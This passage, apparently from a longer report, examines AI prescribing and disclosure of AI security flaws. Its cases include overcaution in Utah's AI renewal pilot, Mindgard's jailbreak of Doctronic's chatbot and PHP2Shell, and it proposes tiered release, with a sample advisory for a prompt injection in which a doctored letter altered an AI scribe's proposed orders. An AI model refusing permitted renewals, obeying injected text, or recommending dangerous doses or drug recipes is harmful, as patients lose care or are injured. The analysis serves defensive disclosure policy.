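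The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, but the state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The article also cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warned that vendors may be able to change an AI tool substantially after its adoption without the same scrutiny. Retuning the system to approve more renewals would be such a change, and a good reason to repeat both the clinical and the security tests.

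It isn't clear how much checking the second phase will involve. The state told the board in a letter that a clinician must review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a sample of 10%. In the third phase, physicians would review only a random sample of renewals, between 5% and 10% according to The Next Web. One in 15 requests now makes a physician hesitate, and most of these would then go to the pharmacy without any physician seeing them.

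#### Test or attack?

Mindgard had only the permission that Doctronic gives every member of the public, which counts against it, but not decisively. It created its own accounts on an open chatbot and didn't break into a closed system, although its legal position would depend on the country and on Doctronic's terms.

Mindgard's test had a mixed purpose. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits from a frightening result, and a test three days after a widely reported launch was bound to attract attention. But it asked how to report the flaws before it published anything, and its timeline records no demand for money. Doctronic, for its part, had a commercial interest in calling the findings harmless. We can't tell from either company's interests who was right about the pilot system.

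Mindgard does best on care. In its ethics statement, the company says it didn't request prescriptions, try to obtain medicines, open real patient records or interfere with real consultations. This is its own account, but it is specific, and Doctronic's public replies criticised the test's relevance rather than how it was conducted. Mindgard arguably went further than it had to. Once the chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose, instructions for making drugs added more to the headlines than to the understanding of prescription safety.

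Mindgard's handling of the result is harder to defend. It reported the flaw privately and warned that it would publish, which an attacker would not do, but it then published sooner than the 45 days that coordinators usually allow. It also included attack text, which raises a separate question about what testers should publish. Doctronic shares the blame for the early date because it appears to have twice closed the report without reading it, which gave Mindgard little reason to wait.

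Mindgard tested Doctronic with reasonable care but disclosed the flaw too hastily. It would have done better to take the case to the CERT Coordination Center after the second closure on 29 January. The centre's usual deadline would then have fallen on 15 March, only 12 days after Mindgard published.

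## What to publish and what to withhold

Mindgard's post on Doctronic included text that had worked in attacks on the chatbot. Patients and regulators had good reason to know that the chatbot could recommend a dangerous opioid dose, but it is less clear that they needed the exact text used. Security researchers have argued for more than thirty years about how much detail to publish.

### The older argument over full disclosure

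In the early 1990s, people who found a software flaw usually told the maker privately and waited, sometimes for years. Frustrated researchers began posting full details of flaws, often with working attack code, on Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, said that companies fixed flaws only when somebody embarrassed them, and that administrators needed the code to check their own machines. Opponents said it gave attack code to people who could never have written it themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for a run of worms, programs that spread between computers on their own.

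Google's Project Zero has defended publishing the details of a flaw after it is fixed. According to TechSpot's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*, the team argues that attackers study each patch and soon work out the flaw, so withholding the details mainly keeps them from defenders. Companies fixed over 95% of the flaws the team found within its 90-day deadline. This suggests that deadlines work, but we can't tell from it whether companies would have been slower if the team had threatened to publish only a warning.

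In 2021, Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a flaw was fixed before releasing details, partly because others feared opportunistic attacks, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. Its early notices also leave out those details, and Willis (2025), who announced the notices, calls them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers".

### What changes with clinical AI

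A manipulation of a language model may be a paragraph of plain English that anyone can paste into a letter, whereas attack code for ordinary software often takes skill to adapt. The manipulation may also work on other products built on the same model, and it may harm a patient before anyone has a lasting fix.

Project Zero's point about patches is also weaker here. Anyone can compare a new version of a web browser with the old one to see what was fixed, but the fix to a hosted AI scribe stays on the supplier's servers. Attackers can still experiment on a public chatbot, though few outsiders can do so on a hospital's scribe.

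Attack text also loses its value as a test once it is public, because a supplier can adjust its product to pass.

There are also good arguments for publishing. Vendors sometimes ignore private reports, as Mindgard found when Doctronic's support system closed its ticket twice. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. It adds that outsiders can't validate the companies' own red-team results because the companies don't release evaluations that others could repeat. If independent testers kept their evidence private too, hospitals would have to take every claim on trust, including those from firms that sell testing. And a hospital with a different scribe can't find out whether that scribe has the same flaw unless somebody runs the same cases on it.

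However, none of this requires giving the text to everyone. When a vendor ignores a report, the public needs a warning that names the product and the danger. An independent and competent person needs the cases to check the claim, and people who test other scribes need them too.

The argument about speed is harder to settle because both sides use it. If AI can turn a hint into a working attack within hours, even a careful warning is dangerous, but withholding the details may also be pointless.

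### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, and some hospital patient portals probably do too. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported two flaws in PHP, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready because AI models can now write working attacks quickly.

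The secret lasted almost ten weeks. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that rumours then began on social media and that Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. PHP brought its release forward by a day, to 21 October. That morning the security firm Chainguard, which had received the patch early so that its users could update on time, published the fix before PHP did. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, complained that attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

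#### Many attempts, few known successes

Some attackers didn't need the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the rumours spread. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses that tried the flaws in the first five days, 17 of them before the official records appeared. CrowdSec also found no mass exploitation, even though it sells protection against such attacks. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that as of 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts, although the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts.

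By 26 October, the only successful attacks publicly reported had been on decoys. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 break-ins on unpatched servers he had set up to be easy to exploit. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws but then withdrawn the statement.

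Later reports mostly agree. Whittaker (2026) wrote on 30 October, in *PHP had a rough week for security*, that the feared wave of mass hacks had not come, although many servers remained unpatched. He also cited Amazon's finding that some attackers exploited the flaws before they became public. A 4 November headline in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an exploit that "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Some victims may not have noticed or disclosed a break-in, so there could have been more successful attacks than the public reports suggest.

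#### Did withholding help?

It probably did. Sanabria, a security analyst, concluded in late October that none of the public exploits worked. Calif and another security company, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones and kept them private. According to SC Media UK, Trail of Bits' chief executive called its exploit "production-grade" and said it worked on standard server setups. So specialists could build a working exploit, which people working from leaks and patches apparently still couldn't do several days later.

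But the flaws were also unusually hard to exploit, large web hosts had patches in advance, and hundreds of sites went offline as a precaution. Nobody can say how much each contributed. Sanabria also mentions research suggesting that public exploits are a poor guide to the exploits criminals have.

Disclosure went differently for a flaw in WordPress, the website software, in July 2026. Searchlight Cyber, the company that found the flaw, published an advisory with temporary controls on the day of the fix but held back its full account of the exploit. Once other people had published working copies of the exploit, the company released its account. Withholding the account gave defenders some time but didn't keep the method secret.

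AI therefore seems to shorten the time from hint to exploit for some flaws, but not every hint leads to immediate harm. Neither case is a good reason to publish the wording used to manipulate an AI scribe. Readers of the PHP leak still had to do the difficult work of building an exploit, whereas the text in a doctored letter may be the whole attack.

#### The costs of silence and of rumour

The PHP case also shows how withholding can go wrong. Greig reports that PHP had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024, but that its security team couldn't agree on a fix and knew of no way to exploit the flaw. The public version of the audit, *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025), omits details of security issues "until fixes are applied". Withholding them was reasonable, but the auditors set no date for releasing them. Whether or not this flaw was among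 those details, withholding with no end date puts no pressure on anyone to finish the fix.

Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details that mattered for a response. People kept recommending one setting as the fix, and nobody mentioned the temporary measure that would have helped. A hospital that hears only "critical flaw" may switch off a system its patients need, or change a setting that does nothing.

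### Tiered release

Tiered release is a compromise between full publication and full withholding. Everyone receives the information they need to protect patients, but only a smaller group receives the details needed to repeat the attack.

| Who | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and model provider | The full finding, with logs and attack text | With the first private report |
| Vetted developers, hospitals and regulators | The test cases and the rules for grading them | As soon as the vetting body approves them |
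| Everyone | The hazard, affected versions, severity, preconditions, signs to look for, controls and retest result | On the agreed date, or sooner if patients are in danger |

Preconditions are what must be true for the flaw to matter, such as the scribe having permission to read outside letters. They let a hospital that has switched off that function see within a minute that the flaw doesn't affect it.

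If the supplier never answers, the public report still comes out at the deadline, without the attack text. Its retest line reads "none: the supplier has not responded", which is embarrassing enough to put some pressure on the supplier.

#### Who should do the vetting

The supplier shouldn't decide who receives the test cases, because it could refuse its critics. A finder that sells security services isn't ideal either, because it may tell its customers first. Searchlight Cyber's customers heard about the WordPress flaw two days before the public did. That is normal in the security business, but a poor hospital shouldn't learn of a danger to its patients later than a rich one.

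A neutral coordinator with clinical advisers would be better. The CERT Coordination Center, which knows how to handle undisclosed flaws, could share the work with ECRI, which understands how hospitals accidentally harm patients. The vetting body would check who the applicant is, which product they build, run or study, and how they will store the cases. It should answer within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, and give reasons for any refusal.

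Even so, independent researchers could be shut out. In their safe-harbour paper, Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programmes, and say that people without connections might never hear back. This impression comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But a vetting body with a small staff and a long queue could easily favour people it knows in the same way.

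The paper proposes that universities vouch for applicants, but that wouldn't help a nurse working alone, so the coordinator could offer people like her supervised access. If she suspects that her hospital's AI scribe has the same flaw, she could watch the coordinator run the cases on a test copy, without keeping the text. The body should also publish how many applications it refuses, so that outsiders can see whether it approves only large institutions.

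#### Keeping the group small, and for how long

Chainguard had a legitimate reason to receive the PHP patch, but it still published early. Every extra recipient adds to the risk of early publication, and most hospitals don't need the test cases because they can switch off the affected function or ask their supplier to run the test. The coordinator can also give the invented patient a different name in each recipient's copy to trace any leak.

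Any decision to withhold test cases needs an end date. The supplier of a hosted scribe can update every customer at once, so the coordinator might release the cases 30 days after the fix, but should wait longer if other products built on the same model still fail them. A limit of one year, with a published reason for any extension, would prevent the kind of delay that followed the PHP audit.

### A public entry for the scribe

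Suppose the rheumatology testers are writing up the doctored letter that changed the scribe's proposed orders in 14 of 50 attempts. Their private report includes the letter, the position of the added text, the name of the underlying model and all 50 drafts. To decide which details to publish, they ask whether knowing each one would change what a hospital does, and how much work it would save an attacker.

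The public entry includes the success rate, because it helps hospitals judge the danger and is of almost no use to an attacker. Hospitals don't need the added text or its position, so the entry omits both. A hospital that stops the scribe from reading letters is safe from this trick wherever the text was.

Whether to publish the model's name is harder to decide. Other hospitals could use it to question their suppliers, but it could also lead attackers to other products that might fail. The testers give the name to the coordinator, who asks the model provider to warn its customers before anyone publishes it.

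The finished entry might look like this:

*Outside letters can change the orders that the scribe proposes*

- Hazard: Text in a letter from outside the hospital can make the scribe propose a wrong drug, dose or frequency. In one test, weekly methotrexate became daily methotrexate, which can kill.
- Affected versions: Release 7.3, in use from 1 February to 30 April 2027. Nobody has tested earlier releases.
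- Severity: Major, or catastrophic if such letters reach many records. The orders changed in 14 of 50 attempts on a staging copy. The testers know of no case involving a real patient.
- Preconditions: The scribe can read outside letters and propose orders, and someone can get a letter into a patient's record.
- Signs to look for: A proposed order that neither the consultation nor the patient's medicine list explains, or a passage in a letter that no clinician would write to another.
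- Controls: Stop the scribe from reading outside letters today. If you can't, switch off its order proposals. Asking doctors to read drafts more carefully is not enough.
- Patients already affected: Search the scribe's logs from 1 February for unexplained orders. Compare each with the patient's last prescription, and phone the patient if they don't match.
- Retest: On release 7.4, the same letter changed no orders in 50 attempts. The true rate could still be as high as about 6%, so keep the ordering system's limit on methotrexate switched on.
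- Test cases: Developers, hospitals, regulators and independent researchers can apply to the coordinator.

A pharmacist could start work on this entry straight away. An attacker would learn from it that letters can carry an attack, but he could have guessed that because prompt injection is widely known. He wouldn't learn what to write, and he probably has no AI scribe to practise on. A dishonest member of hospital staff might have one, so the entry isn't completely safe to publish.

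The testers can try the draft entry on two people before publishing it. They ask a pharmacist from another hospital to read it and say what she would do. If she has to phone the testers for help, the entry needs more detail. They also give it to a security tester who hasn't seen the case. She has a day to try to reproduce the flaw on the staging copy of the old release, and she can use an AI model to help.

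If the tester with the entry succeeds, the team can check whether the entry helped by having a second tester try without it. If only the first tester succeeds, the entry may say too much, although two people are too few to be sure. If both succeed, withholding the text protects patients very little, and hospitals need the warning sooner.

### Checking the claim without the text

A reader of this entry can't repeat the 50 attempts or judge whether the letter resembled anything a real clinic would receive. The supplier could call the test unrealistic, and a testing firm could exaggerate its result, with little risk that anyone would prove them wrong. Other researchers can't build on the method either. Longpre and colleagues warn that overcautious researchers may share findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce and can delay public warnings.

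A trusted third party can restore much of this by rerunning the cases and publishing its own count. Suppose the coordinator repeats the 50 attempts on release 7.3. If the orders change 11 times, chance could explain the difference from the testers' 14. If they change only twice, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the testers and the coordinator would have to find out what they did differently. The coordinator's clinicians should also read the letter and state publicly whether it was plausible.

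The rerun has to use the version that failed. If the product is hosted, that version may disappear as soon as the supplier fixes it, and then nobody can confirm or refute the original claim. The supplier should therefore keep a frozen copy in a closed test environment until the coordinator has finished. If the supplier refuses, the public entry should record the refusal.

The testers can also publish a digital fingerprint of their case file, a long number computed from its contents. When the file becomes public, anyone can recompute the number and confirm that the testers haven't changed their evidence since publishing the fingerprint. They should add a page of random characters to the file before computing the number, because otherwise someone who guessed a short attack text could use the fingerprint to check the guess.

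Even with a third-party check, outsiders have to trust the coordinator that carries it out. The coordinator may depend on suppliers for access or funding, so it should publish who pays it and let a second body repeat a sample of its checks.
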